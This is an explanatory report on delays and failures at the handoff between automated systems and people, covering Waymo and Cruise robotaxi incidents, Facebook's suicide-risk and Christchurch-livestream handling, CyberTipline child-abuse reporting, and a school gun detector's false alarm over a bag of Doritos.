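The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) reports that all seven companies refused to reveal how often their cars ask for help. Waymo's staffing gives a rough upper limit for its fleet, which drives about 4 million miles a week, or an average of 23,800 an hour. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 assistants could handle at most 8,400 requests an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles driven. The real rate must be lower because staff need some slack, but staffing alone isn't enough to estimate how much lower.

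Markey's office pays a lot of attention to signal delay. The median one-way delay between a Waymo car and a remote center is 150 milliseconds for US centers and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. The extra tenth of a second matters little when the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, since the assistant presumably spends most of that time looking at the scene and answering. It would matter much more for remote driving. Research cited by Markey's office suggests that remote driving can become dangerous at a delay of 300 milliseconds. Tesla, which allows remote driving, gave no figure for its delay. Waymo did not disclose how long its slowest requests wait, which would be more useful than the average.

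The companies also assured Markey that their cars would reject dangerous advice. In one of Waymo's demonstration videos, a car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it. But the NTSB found that after an assistant gave another Waymo car incorrect information, the car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. Rejecting a wrong answer is much harder for a car than rejecting a path its sensors show to be blocked, because the car requests the answer when its own software is uncertain.

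Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that Waymo has remote human drivers "in a very real sense", even if they are not full teleoperators. Koopman has a point when a remote assistant's answer decides whether the car goes, because advising is then closer to driving. Still, a remote assistant can't brake for a child who runs into the road, so the car has to be safe on its own until the answer arrives.

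### The Cruise collision

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The fullest account is in a filing by Cruise (2024), which contains an investigation report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

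| Seconds from contact with the Cruise car | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts moving again |
| 5.8 | The software detects a mismatch in wheel rotation and orders an immediate stop |
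| 8.8 | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 meters) |

Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid hitting her. It would have had to start braking by the time she landed in its lane, and a human driver would probably have hit her too. But an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and found out what had happened before driving on.

The car drove on because its software misjudged where the impact had been. To locate a collision, the software used its record of nearby objects from just before contact. The woman was lying on the road, and the laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which pointed toward the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. It chose to pull over in the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop and staying there, as it would have done after a frontal impact.

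The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the position as a place to stop. The car moved forward at up to 7.7 mph to look for a better one.

The car drove on because its software had the wrong location, not because it failed to recognize a pedestrian. After a collision, Cruise's software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible person, so it was already allowing for the possibility that it had hit someone.

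### When pulling over is the wrong default

Pulling over after a collision usually makes sense because a car that stays in a traffic lane can cause a second crash, which is the main weakness of the minimal risk maneuver described in the previous section. But pulling over is safe only if nobody is under the car or caught on it.

Like any interim measure, moving the car out of the lane after a collision should do more good than harm. If moving does 1,000 times as much harm to a trapped person as clearing the lane prevents, it is worthwhile only when the chance that someone is trapped is below about one in 1,000. The chance may well be that low across all collisions, including scraped bumpers, but it is far higher when the car has just hit something that could be a person. A rule of moving after every collision can therefore be very dangerous in a particular case, even if it works on average,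 unless the car first checks whether someone could be trapped.

Data available to Cruise's software indicated that someone might be trapped. The car's left front wheel had run over something, triggering the anti-lock brakes. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera from the impact until the final stop, but the software detected her legs only briefly and did not track them. At 3.8 seconds, her body's resistance to the car's motion activated traction control. The car stopped only when the difference in wheel rotation put it into a degraded state, a response meant for malfunctions. Cruise's chief executive at the time said the car might otherwise have kept driving for up to 100 feet or a full block to find a place to pull over.

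The software could have checked its assumption by keeping the car still until a human had looked at the camera images. In the Tempe crash, a one-second pause used up most of the time left to brake, but this car had already stopped. Waiting would have blocked a lane for a while, but it would not have dragged anyone. Instead, the car moved off again after a twentieth of a second, before any remote assistant could have advised it.

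Cruise's remote staff in Arizona received a report of the collision. According to notes from later interviews, one assistant recalled that "you could see and hear the bumps", and another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not question either of them, and Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation never established exactly what the remote team saw. According to notes from a Cruise meeting the next morning, the "minor collision" label came from remote assistance. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's timeline, in which the software classified the impact and began the maneuver within two seconds.

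Cruise then took hours to get the evidence to its own employees. The full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system didn't notify staff until 6:28 a.m., after it had processed all the car's other data. An engineer had already worked out from other records that the car had probably dragged the woman, and posted this to colleagues at 3:45 a.m. Yet Cruise kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car had stopped immediately after hitting her.

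In its first meetings with regulators, Cruise played or tried to play the video, sometimes over a poor connection, without mentioning the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24 and accused the company of not disclosing the car's second movement. The California Public Utilities Commission later ordered Cruise to explain why it should not face penalties for giving incomplete information.

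Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead regulators, but it did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024) also points out that the law firm's clients included General Motors, whose internal discussions the report leaves out. These limits affect the conclusions about Cruise's motives more than the technical findings. Exponent also relied on Cruise's data, but the sequence of events it describes is damaging to the company. Cruise gave the same basic explanation in its recall.

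Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered the software in 950 vehicles. It said that after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground, a car could try to pull over when it should have stayed still. Cruise reported that its new software would have kept the car still on October 2. NHTSA (2023), the US road safety regulator, recorded that Cruise had installed the update in its supervised test cars, and Cruise promised to install it in driverless cars before they returned to the road. Cars with the update apparently still pull over after other collisions, which is reasonable if the software can now distinguish those from collisions where the car should stay still.

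Waymo told Markey that its cars also pull over after a collision, with or without human confirmation, and that an alert is designed to reach a human in about a tenth of a second. The company did not explain how the car would recognize a person trapped underneath.

### When many cars ask at once

On December 20, 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the outage affected as many as 130,000 customers at one point and that videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

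Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistant before crossing. So many cars sent requests at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

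Waymo's account is plausible but incomplete. The 7,000 crossings show that the cars could often manage, but they don't show how often the cars needed an answer, how long they waited for one or how many assistants were working. Waymo also blames the scale of the outage for the gridlock, and with so many signals dark, traffic would certainly have been bad even without its cars.

Waymo told Markey that a car may request help even when it can confidently proceed, as an extra safeguard. This normally delays the car by a few seconds, but during the outage it became one reason cars stood still. A time limit like the one in the UN rule for automated cars could have helped. After waiting, say, ten seconds, a robotaxi that could confidently proceed would have crossed as it would at any four-way stop.

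Adding staff for the average load would not have solved the problem. Take an invented fleet of 1,000 cars, each of which needs help 1% of the time. On average, ten cars need help at any moment. If their problems are unrelated, 20 assistants are enough more than 99.8% of the time. But if one event can affect many cars, the number needing help varies much more. For n cars that each need help with probability p,

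variance = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between any two cars' need for help. It is 0 if their problems are unrelated and 1 if they always need help together. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how far the number typically strays from its average.

| | 1,000 cars | 3,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Average number needing help | 10 | 30 |
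| Standard deviation, unrelated problems (ρ = 0) | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| Standard deviation, slightly related problems (ρ = 0.01) | 10.4 | 30.3 |

A larger fleet is easier to staff if the cars' problems are unrelated, because the standard deviation of the number of calls falls from 31% of the average to 18%. But if the problems have a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation stays at about 100% of the average however much the fleet grows. This may be why a procedure that worked in earlier, smaller outages failed in a larger one.

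A blackout is more extreme than either case. If 500 of the 1,000 cars request help within about a minute and each answer takes 30 seconds, 20 assistants need more than 12 minutes to reach the last car, which may then come to another dark signal a block later. A company therefore has to plan for the largest number of cars that one event could stop, and the average number of requests is almost no help in estimating that.

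### What changed after the outage

During the outage, city officials urged residents to stay off the streets. Waymo paused its service, had its cars pull over and park, and returned them to depots in groups. Hoodline (2025) reports that city officials sharply criticized the stalled cars. Waymo promised to improve its emergency procedures, coordinate with the mayor's team, and update its training for first responders.

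Its main technical change was to send cars information about regional power failures so that they cross dark intersections more decisively. Reducing the number of questions is probably better than hiring enough people to answer them all, because a human adds little by confirming that a signal is dark when the whole neighborhood has no power. But police directed traffic by hand at some intersections that Saturday. A car that treats such an intersection as a four-way stop could drive against an officer's signals, so it still needs to check for an officer before it goes.

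Waymo wrote in February 2026 that it tracks requests by city, time of day and expected mileage to make sure it has enough staff. This lets it plan for a Friday evening but not for a blackout. Waymo can also shift work between centers and bring in more assistants, but it did not say how many or how fast. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors how busy its assistants are and makes fewer cars available when they are overloaded. This limits new trips, but assistants must still answer requests from cars already on the road.

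The federal inquiries of early 2026 focused mostly on issues that don't explain the backlog in San Francisco. Carter (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, asked the Transportation Department to investigate assistants based abroad. Markey (2026) called on NHTSA to oversee remote assistance, citing the assistants' locations, their qualifications and signal delays. Markey also demanded to know how often cars call remote staff, which is more relevant because regulators need that number to judge whether a company has enough staff for a surge.

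An earthquake would be a stronger test. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Koopman urging regulators to prepare for one and to require proof that robotaxis would handle it properly. An earthquake could cut phone networks as well as power, so cars might lose contact with remote staff just when many cars need help. Waymo says a car without a connection can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. If hundreds of cars did this at once, some might find no free space, and others might park on streets that fire engines need.

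## Social media reports waiting for moderators and police

Unlike a robotaxi company, which can limit how many cars it puts on the road, a social network can't easily limit how many people post, and the person in danger may live in a country where the network has no staff. Since 2017 Facebook, whose parent company is now called Meta, has used software to look for people who may be about to kill themselves and flag them to reviewers. The reviewers can pass the most serious cases to emergency services, so a flag may wait in more than one queue before anyone sets out to help.

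### How Facebook finds and ranks posts

Facebook used to rely on friends and relatives to report worrying posts, but many posts went unreported or reached reviewers too late, according to Facebook (2018). Live video made the problem more urgent. The legal scholar Mason Marks pointed out in MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018) that people had been livestreaming suicides since the service began.

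The company first tried a list of keywords, but this couldn't separate suicidal posts from complaints about homework. The company then trained software on posts that users had reported and on the reviewers' decisions about them. Like CMD-1, the crisis message detector described earlier, the software learned a weight for each short phrase. One model scored the post and another scored the comments under it. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then combined these scores with the time of day, the day of the week and the type of post.

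Facebook later added neural networks, including one that scored individual comments and was trained on comments from cases that reviewers had escalated. The final model used the average, the maximum and several percentiles of these scores. The maximum is useful because a single comment such as "Tell me where you are" may be more informative than 20 comments such as "I'm here for you".

Early versions still flagged too many harmless posts for the reviewers to handle. Card (2018) explains in *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* that the developers solved this with a better set of harmless examples. Most Facebook posts look nothing like a suicide note, so a model learns little from them. The developers instead used posts that a user had reported as suicidal but a reviewer had judged harmless. These contained the jokes and exaggerations that the model kept getting wrong.

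Comments are a slow signal because a friend has to see the post, become worried and write something. At four in the morning, one of the times Facebook's experts consider risky, most friends are asleep. The software can still score the post itself, but it has less evidence for people with few friends online.

Business Insider's *Inside Facebook's suicide algorithm* (2019) reports that Facebook's software gave nearly every post a score from 0 to 1 for the risk of imminent harm. Facebook has explained only that a "sufficiently high score" sends a post to reviewers. By contrast, CMD-1's developers published their cutoff and the number of false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss. Without these figures for Facebook's system, outsiders can't tell how cautious it is.

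### From the reviewer to the police

The next steps are the same whether a user or the software flagged the post. A reviewer on the first team reads it without seeing the author's name. If the danger looks imminent, the case goes to a smaller team whose members have worked in jobs such as law enforcement or crisis hotlines. This team can see more about the person and decides whether to contact the emergency services.

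Hiding the name protects the author's privacy but removes context. Dan Reidenberg, a suicide prevention expert who helped Facebook launch the program, told Business Insider that the company needed to look at a person's history to judge the risk accurately. The first reviewer decides without most of that history, and any case they wrongly dismiss never reaches the people who could have checked it.

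Facebook tried to shorten several of these stages. It ranked reports by urgency, as Crisis Text Line does with texters, and built a tool that marks the points in a video where comments, reactions and reports increase, so that reviewers needn't watch from the beginning. Another tool finds contact details for the right local responders. According to *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (Rosen, 2017), reports marked as urgent reached local authorities "twice as quickly" as others.

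That claim is hard to interpret because Rosen gives no times, so the halved delay could be five minutes or five hours. The urgent reports probably also included the clearest cases, which reviewers could have decided faster regardless of the order in which they saw them.

According to Facebook's 2018 description, the person who wrote the post saw support options only after a reviewer decided they might be at risk, the next time they opened Facebook. These options included helpline numbers and a prompt to contact a friend, with suggested wording. A helpline number is nearly harmless, so the software could have shown one immediately. Meta immediately shows a support message to anyone who tries to search for terms related to suicide or self-harm, according to its *Suicide prevention*.

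### Many referrals, no published results

The number of referrals has grown, although the published figures count different things. In late 2017, Facebook reported that its software's flags had led to more than 100 wellness checks (visits by police or other responders to see whether someone is safe) in one month. About a year later, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company had helped responders reach around 3,500 people in a year. Meta (2026) reports more than 19,000 referrals worldwide in 2025 for posts on Facebook and Instagram, or about 52 a day.

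Zuckerberg described the 3,500 as people "who needed help", but Facebook would not tell MPR News how many of the checks had turned out to be real emergencies. The company may not have known, as a spokesperson said at the time that first responders usually keep the outcome confidential.

If half of the 19,000 referrals in 2025 concerned real emergencies, responders made about 9,500 unneeded visits, and if only one in ten did, they made about 17,100. An unneeded visit can have lasting consequences. Business Insider describes a case in which police took a person to a hospital for a mental health evaluation even though the person had told them they weren't suicidal.

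The lack of outcome data also limits what the software can learn. It is trained on reviewers' judgments of posts, without records of what happened to the people who wrote them. If reviewers consistently overlook one kind of distress, the software will probably learn to overlook it too.

Halsband and Heinrichs (2022), in *AI, Suicide Prevention and the Limits of Beneficence*, note that the reviewers' criteria are also unpublished. They apply a standard test from medical ethics, under which a duty to rescue someone exists only if, among other things, the action will probably prevent the harm. They conclude that Facebook has no such duty, but that private companies can still play an important part in suicide prevention if they follow rules that protect people's autonomy. Facebook orders wellness checks but has published nothing that would show whether they probably prevent harm.

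Meta still uses AI to rank reported posts, videos and livestreams, and staff review them and contact emergency services when they see an imminent risk. It uses the detection software "in many countries". In 2019 it did not use the software in the European Union, where privacy law requires specific consent for collecting sensitive health information. A suicidal person there depended on somebody else to report the post.

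Meta announced in July 2026 that it was building a way to contact emergency services about conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI. It also announced alerts to parents about teenagers' chats. A human will review each flagged conversation before an alert goes out, according to Good Morning America.

### Why a suicidal broadcast may stay online

A flagged post normally stays visible while it waits for review. *Partnering with Experts to Protect People from Self-Harm and Suicide* (Davis, 2019) explains that Facebook removes posts that celebrate or promote suicide but allows people to admit to self-harm so that friends and family can offer help. A friend may know where the person lives and whom to call, and doesn't have to wait for a reviewer. Reidenberg argues on Meta's website that if someone shares their pain and the platform removes the post, "we've missed a chance to save someone's life."

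*Building a Safer Community With New Suicide Prevention Tools* (Callison-Burch, Guadagno and Davis, 2017) announced tools for Facebook Live that let viewers contact the person broadcasting or report the video. Cutting the video would end the person's contact with those viewers, and it would deprive reviewers and responders of information about where the person is and whether they are still safe.

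If the company leaves the broadcast up, viewers may watch someone die. Some may be children or suicidal themselves, and a hostile viewer can urge the person on. Leaving it up is therefore justified only while somebody can still use it to help. The company should end the video once responders have arrived or help is no longer possible.

Meta tries not to recommend recorded posts in which people discuss their own suicidal thoughts. This reduces the number of strangers who see the posts without hiding them from friends, who might notice that someone is in danger. No friend can see a private chatbot conversation, so if the software misses the danger, there may be nobody else to report it.

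### The Christchurch broadcast

On March 15, 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, killing 51 people, and broadcast part of the attack on Facebook Live. Rosen (2019), in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, gives the company's timeline:

| Time from the start of the broadcast | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 minutes | The broadcast begins |
| 17 minutes | It ends, after fewer than 200 views and no user reports |
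| 29 minutes | A user reports the video for the first time |
| Not published | Police contact Facebook, which removes the video within minutes |

People viewed the original video about 4,000 times before Facebook removed it. *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) emphasizes how quickly the company acted once police contacted it. But neither account gives the time of that contact, so the delay between the first user report and the removal is unknown.

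Facebook's software never flagged the video, so strictly speaking there was no handoff gap, and the company depended on viewers to report it. If each of 200 views had an independent 1% chance of leading to a report, the chance of no report would be 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. With a 5% chance per view, it would be less than one in 25,000. The viewers were therefore very unlikely to report what they saw. Some may have left within seconds or not understood it, and others may have sympathized with the gunman. At least one of the people who captured and spread the video used 8chan, an online forum.

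Facebook gave fast review to reports about live videos because responders might still be able to intervene. In 2018 it extended this to videos that had ended within the past few hours, but only if the user reported them for suicide. The first report of the Christchurch video came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended and gave a reason other than suicide, so Facebook handled it under other procedures instead of giving it fast review. The same happened with a number of later reports.

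The rule had a sensible origin, since an ambulance may still save a person who has just stopped broadcasting a suicide attempt. But the same urgency applies to a shooting, because the gunman may keep firing after the broadcast ends.

The lack of reports during the first 17 minutes did more damage than the wrong category on the report made at 29 minutes. Reviewing that report quickly would have been too late to interrupt the broadcast. It might have reduced the 4,000 views, but it may not have contained the video, because an 8chan user had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site before anyone alerted Facebook.

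The case for leaving a suicidal broadcast up depends on viewers being able to help the person on screen. Viewers of an attack can't talk the gunman out of it, and the gunman may be killing people partly to be seen. The video might help police, but a platform can stop showing the broadcast to the public and still keep the recording, or even the live feed, for investigators.

### Could software have caught it?

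Rosen gives two reasons why the software missed the attack. The software had very few similar videos to learn from, and ordinary broadcasts of video games can look much like the attack video. Rosen argues that if the software flagged thousands of games, reviewers could miss the real emergencies.

This is an extreme case of the base rate problem. Rosen mentions "millions" of live broadcasts a day. Suppose there are two million, the software wrongly flags 0.1% of them, and one attack like this occurs each year.

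- False flags: 2,000,000 × 0.001 = 2,000 a day, or 730,000 a year
- Work at five minutes per flag: about 167 hours a day, enough to keep seven reviewers constantly busy
- Flags per reviewer: 96 in an eight-hour shift, or about 22,000 in a year of 230 shifts
- Time until one reviewer can expect to see an attack: 730,000 / 22,000 ≈ 33 years

Facebook had about 15,000 content reviewers at the time, so it could easily have afforded the staff, but keeping them alert would have been much harder. A reviewer who has watched games for years may well dismiss the one real attack within seconds. The company would need a far more accurate detector, or would have to test reviewers regularly with realistic examples.

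Some people suggested a short delay on live video, like the one some television stations use. Rosen rejected the idea because of the number of broadcasts, and because a delay would slow user reports and the response to them. The second argument is stronger. A television delay works because an employee is watching the broadcast and can cut it off. Nobody at Facebook was watching this one, so a 30-second delay would have shown viewers the same 17 minutes, 30 seconds later.

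### What changed after the attack

Copies became a larger problem than the original. In the first 24 hours, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 more after they had appeared. About one in five of the copies it caught had therefore been posted before it acted, and these figures exclude any copies it never found.

Matching software is good at recognizing identical files, but people had filmed their screens, re-edited the footage and cut it into news reports. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions. It also began comparing soundtracks, which can identify a copy even when the picture has changed too much to match.

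Rosen announced that Facebook was re-examining its reporting rules so that more categories than suicide would get fast review. The company also planned to improve its matching, explore whether AI could react faster to live attacks, and share links to such videos with other companies. In May 2019 it announced that it would suspend people from Facebook Live after one serious violation of its rules. A suspension can stop a known offender from broadcasting, but it doesn't help detect an attack by someone with no previous violations.

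### From the platform to the police

A platform can remove child sexual abuse material immediately, because it has no reason to leave the file online in the hope that a viewer will help. But the child may still be in danger after the file is removed, and finding the child is a job for the police.

US platforms that become aware of such material must report it to the CyberTipline, which the nonprofit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) operates. According to Pfefferkorn's *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, NCMEC tries to work out where the user is, may also try to locate the victim, and sends the report to the relevant law enforcement agency. The police then have to decide whether to investigate.

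A central problem with the CyberTipline, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, was that police could not accurately judge which reports to investigate first. A report about an old image that thousands of people have shared may look much like one about a child who is being abused now. The full study of the same name, by Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024), credits the CyberTipline with rescuing children and leading to the arrest of abusers, but it also found a widespread belief that the system was not living up to its potential after 26 years.

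The volume of reports makes this worse. Meta's services alone sent more than 27 million in 2022. NCMEC counted 20.5 million reports from all sources in 2024, or about 56,000 a day. That was down from 36.2 million in 2023, partly because NCMEC had begun to let platforms combine reports about the same incident.

### When nobody at the platform has opened the file

Platforms find much of this material by comparing hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and identical files have identical hashes. If an upload has the same hash as a known abuse image, the software can report it without anyone looking at it. Reporting this way is fast and spares employees from seeing the image, but in the United States it can create a much longer delay later.

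The US Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. Police can generally open a file without a warrant if a company employee has already opened it, because they learn only what the private search already revealed. An officer who opens a file that no employee has opened may be conducting a new search.

In *United States v. Wilson*, decided by the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court in 2021, Google's software had matched four email attachments to images that an employee had previously classified as child abuse. Nobody at Google opened the attachments before reporting them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which forwarded them to police unopened. An officer viewed them without a warrant, then used what they showed to obtain warrants for the suspect's email account and home. The court ruled that the officer's viewing was an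 illegal search and overturned the conviction.

Other federal appeals courts disagree about how much a hash match proves. The Fifth Circuit in 2018 and the Sixth in 2020 allowed police to open matched files, reasoning that a match already made the contents nearly certain. The Second Circuit agreed with the Ninth in 2024, but upheld the conviction because the police had acted in good faith. Cautious investigators therefore often get a warrant first.

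Getting that warrant can take days or weeks, according to The Decoder's *Using AI to detect and report child abuse material on social media*, and evidence may disappear in the meantime. NCMEC faces the same restriction, so it can't open the file for the police. Automated reports also often lack the details that a warrant application needs, and those details may be in the file that the officer can't yet open.

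US law allows police to search without a warrant in an emergency. But they first have to know there is one, and the only evidence of it may be in the unopened file.

A minute of human review at the platform could save the police several days, whereas in most of the earlier cases human review caused delays. If an employee had spent one minute on each of Meta's 27 million reports in 2022, that would have taken 450,000 hours, or about 250 people working 1,800 hours a year. A company of Meta's size could afford this, though the true number would be higher because one report can contain many files. The greater burden would fall on the employees, who would spend their working days looking at images of abused children.

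A reasonable compromise would be to have people open the files that software has not matched to a known image, since these are the most likely to show recent abuse. Federal law requires platforms to report the abuse they find but not to look for it, because a company that searches on government orders may count as the government's agent, which would make its searches subject to the Fourth Amendment. Congress therefore can't easily solve the problem by ordering companies to search and review everything.

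### Tips that police can't use

Human review could also filter out reports that don't describe a crime. Investigators have complained that Meta sends them thousands of tips a month, many of which are "just kind of junk", according to Briefly's *Meta's AI sending junk' tips to DoJ, US child abuse investigators say*, which excerpts a Guardian investigation. Some of the unusable tips contained nothing criminal. Others may have involved a crime, but the images, videos or text needed to investigate it were missing or redacted.

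Useless tips delay the response to useful ones. Suppose a police unit receives 2,000 tips a month and needs 20 minutes to assess each. Assessing them all takes 667 hours, the working time of about four investigators, before anyone interviews a witness or visits a home. Ranking the tips would help, as it does for crisis texts, but police have little basis for ranking a tip that arrives without its key image.

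Platforms have little incentive to send fewer reports. They risk large fines if they knowingly fail to report apparent abuse, while a weak tip costs them almost nothing and leaves police to check it. In a letter to US Senator Chuck Grassley, Meta acknowledged that in many countries CyberTipline reports can arrive faster than law enforcement can assess and act on them.

*Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) describes several improvements in the months after the Stanford study. For instance, the REPORT Act, a federal law enacted in May 2024, requires platforms to preserve reported material for a year instead of 90 days. The longer period doesn't reduce the time a tip waits to be investigated, but it makes evidence less likely to be deleted in the meantime.

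Meta also alerts law enforcement directly when it learns that someone is at imminent risk. Police can send Meta emergency requests, for example to find out who is behind an account. According to Meta's letter, US authorities sent more than 9,000 such requests in 2024, and the company resolved them in an average of 67 minutes, and faster when they concerned suicide or child safety. That average doesn't include the time before an officer recognized the emergency and sent the request.

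## A school gun detector and a cancellation that did not reach everyone

In most of the earlier cases, the main worry was that help would reach a real emergency too late. At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, three people dismissed a false alarm within two minutes, but armed police still arrived 17 minutes later.

The alarm came from Gun Detect, software from the Virginia company Omnilert that searches video from a school's existing cameras for visible guns. Baltimore County Public Schools introduced it in 2023. WYPR (2023) quoted the district's head of school safety as saying "seconds matter" and reported that alerts would go to administrators, school resource officers (police officers who work in schools) and the county police.

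An alert passes through two human checks. Omnilert's monitoring staff look at it first and forward it if it may show a weapon (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). The district's safety staff then either validate it and call the police or cancel it, in which case nothing more should happen. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) explains that principals and other staff also receive alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

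### What happened on October 20, 2025

Four football players were eating Doritos outside the school that evening while they waited for a ride home. The district and the police later published a joint timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police liaison review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
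| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and several officials in November 2026. According to their complaint, as described in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), eight officers ran toward them, several with guns drawn. The officers handcuffed and searched all four students and found no weapon. One officer told them afterward, "thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem."

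The accounts agree on the times but differ on other points. The district's statement describes only the district's own review, but according to the complaint, Omnilert's staff looked at the image, missed the error and forwarded it. Hoodline (2025) reported that police handcuffed one student, while the complaint says they handcuffed all four.

The cause of the alert is disputed. An Omnilert spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education, which investigated after several complaints, concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, not just to the bag. Taki Allen, the 16-year-old holding the bag, described his pose as "two hands and one finger out", according to BABL AI's *AI Gun Detection System Mistakes Student's Bag of Chips for Weapon*. Both explanations could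 be true, since a shiny object and a pointing finger could together look like a gun.

According to the inspector general's account, reported by the Baltimore Banner, the principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The principal also tried to contact safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the school grounds. According to the complaint, the principal opened the alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation and sent a screenshot to the resource officer without checking whether the alert was still active. The published accounts don't establish whether the principal tried to reach safety staff before or after sending the screenshot.

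### How a canceled alert became a police call

The system sent the alert and its cancellation as separate text messages. The inspector general found that someone enlarging the image on a phone could easily miss the second message. People then passed on the alert by screenshot and phone call, but not the cancellation, which remained in the text messages and in Omnilert's system. Simpson reports that the responding officers had not seen the cancellation.

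The alert also looked better supported at each step, although everyone was relying on the same few seconds of video. The software had found an object that might be a gun. The principal received an alert that Omnilert's staff had already forwarded, and the resource officer heard about it from the principal. By the time patrol officers set out, it had become a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon", which sounds as though somebody had seen a gun.

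Repeating a report adds no evidence, but it can easily look like confirmation. In odds form, Bayes' rule is:

odds after a report = odds before × P(report if there is a gun) / P(report if there is no gun)

Suppose the odds of a gun are 1 to 99, and a witness is 20 times as likely to report a gun when there is one as when there isn't. One report raises the probability of a gun to 17%. A second, independent witness raises it to 80%. If the second person only passed on what the first one saw, the probability is still 17%. An officer can't tell these situations apart unless the caller explains where the information came from.

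The cancellation should have lowered the probability sharply. Suppose 1% of the alerts that reach the district show a real gun, and that safety staff wrongly cancel 5% of those and correctly cancel 99% of the rest. The chance that a canceled alert shows a real gun is then

(0.01 × 0.05) / (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 0.05%, or about one in 2,000.

Some people would send police even at those odds, because a school shooting is so terrible. But a call to the safety office would have taken perhaps a minute, and officers who knew that three people had already rejected the alert could have approached the students without drawing their guns.

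The second route to the police also offered little protection against a real gun. If the safety staff had validated the alert at 7:06 and police had needed the same six minutes, officers would have arrived at 7:12, five minutes before the principal's call. That call could have helped only if the safety staff had wrongly canceled a real alert.

### Automation bias or poor communication?

Automation bias may have played a part. Omnilert's reviewers forwarded a harmless image, and the principal watched the video and still reported it. Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian article, reports the complaint's claim that the software labeled the object a gun with 90% confidence, a figure that could influence anyone who saw it.

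Other explanations are possible, though. Omnilert's reviewers may forward any doubtful image because they know the district will check it again. A principal who can't tell what a student is holding also has a good reason to report it, since missing a gun is far worse than raising a false alarm. The software also did not sway the three people who canceled the alert.

The communication failure was probably the main cause. If the principal had seen the cancellation, there would very likely have been no call. A more skeptical principal who missed the cancellation might still have called. The patrol officers were acting on a колleague's call and had no software output to over-trust. Police say they responded proportionally to the information they had, according to Particle.news' *False AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag Prompts Review of School Surveillance*. That is a reasonable defense of the decision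 to go, but a weaker one of handcuffing four teenagers when the image showed only one.

Allen and the other three students are Black, and his grandfather has questioned whether the principal would have called if they had been white. The inspector general found that the software "did not show any bias", because it analyzes objects and does not consider race. That reasoning is incomplete, because a detector can raise more false alarms for dark-skinned people without using race as an input. Only a comparison of false alarm rates would show whether this one does. The finding also doesn't address the grandfather's question, which was about the principal's decision.

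### Making a cancellation reach everyone

The district retrained administrators and its police partners in November 2025 and told administrators to contact senior safety or school officials directly if an alert worries them. Training had been a weakness, and the inspector general couldn't confirm that staff had attended the original sessions because the district provided no attendance logs. But training relies on a worried person remembering the procedure, so the system should also make the mistake harder to repeat.

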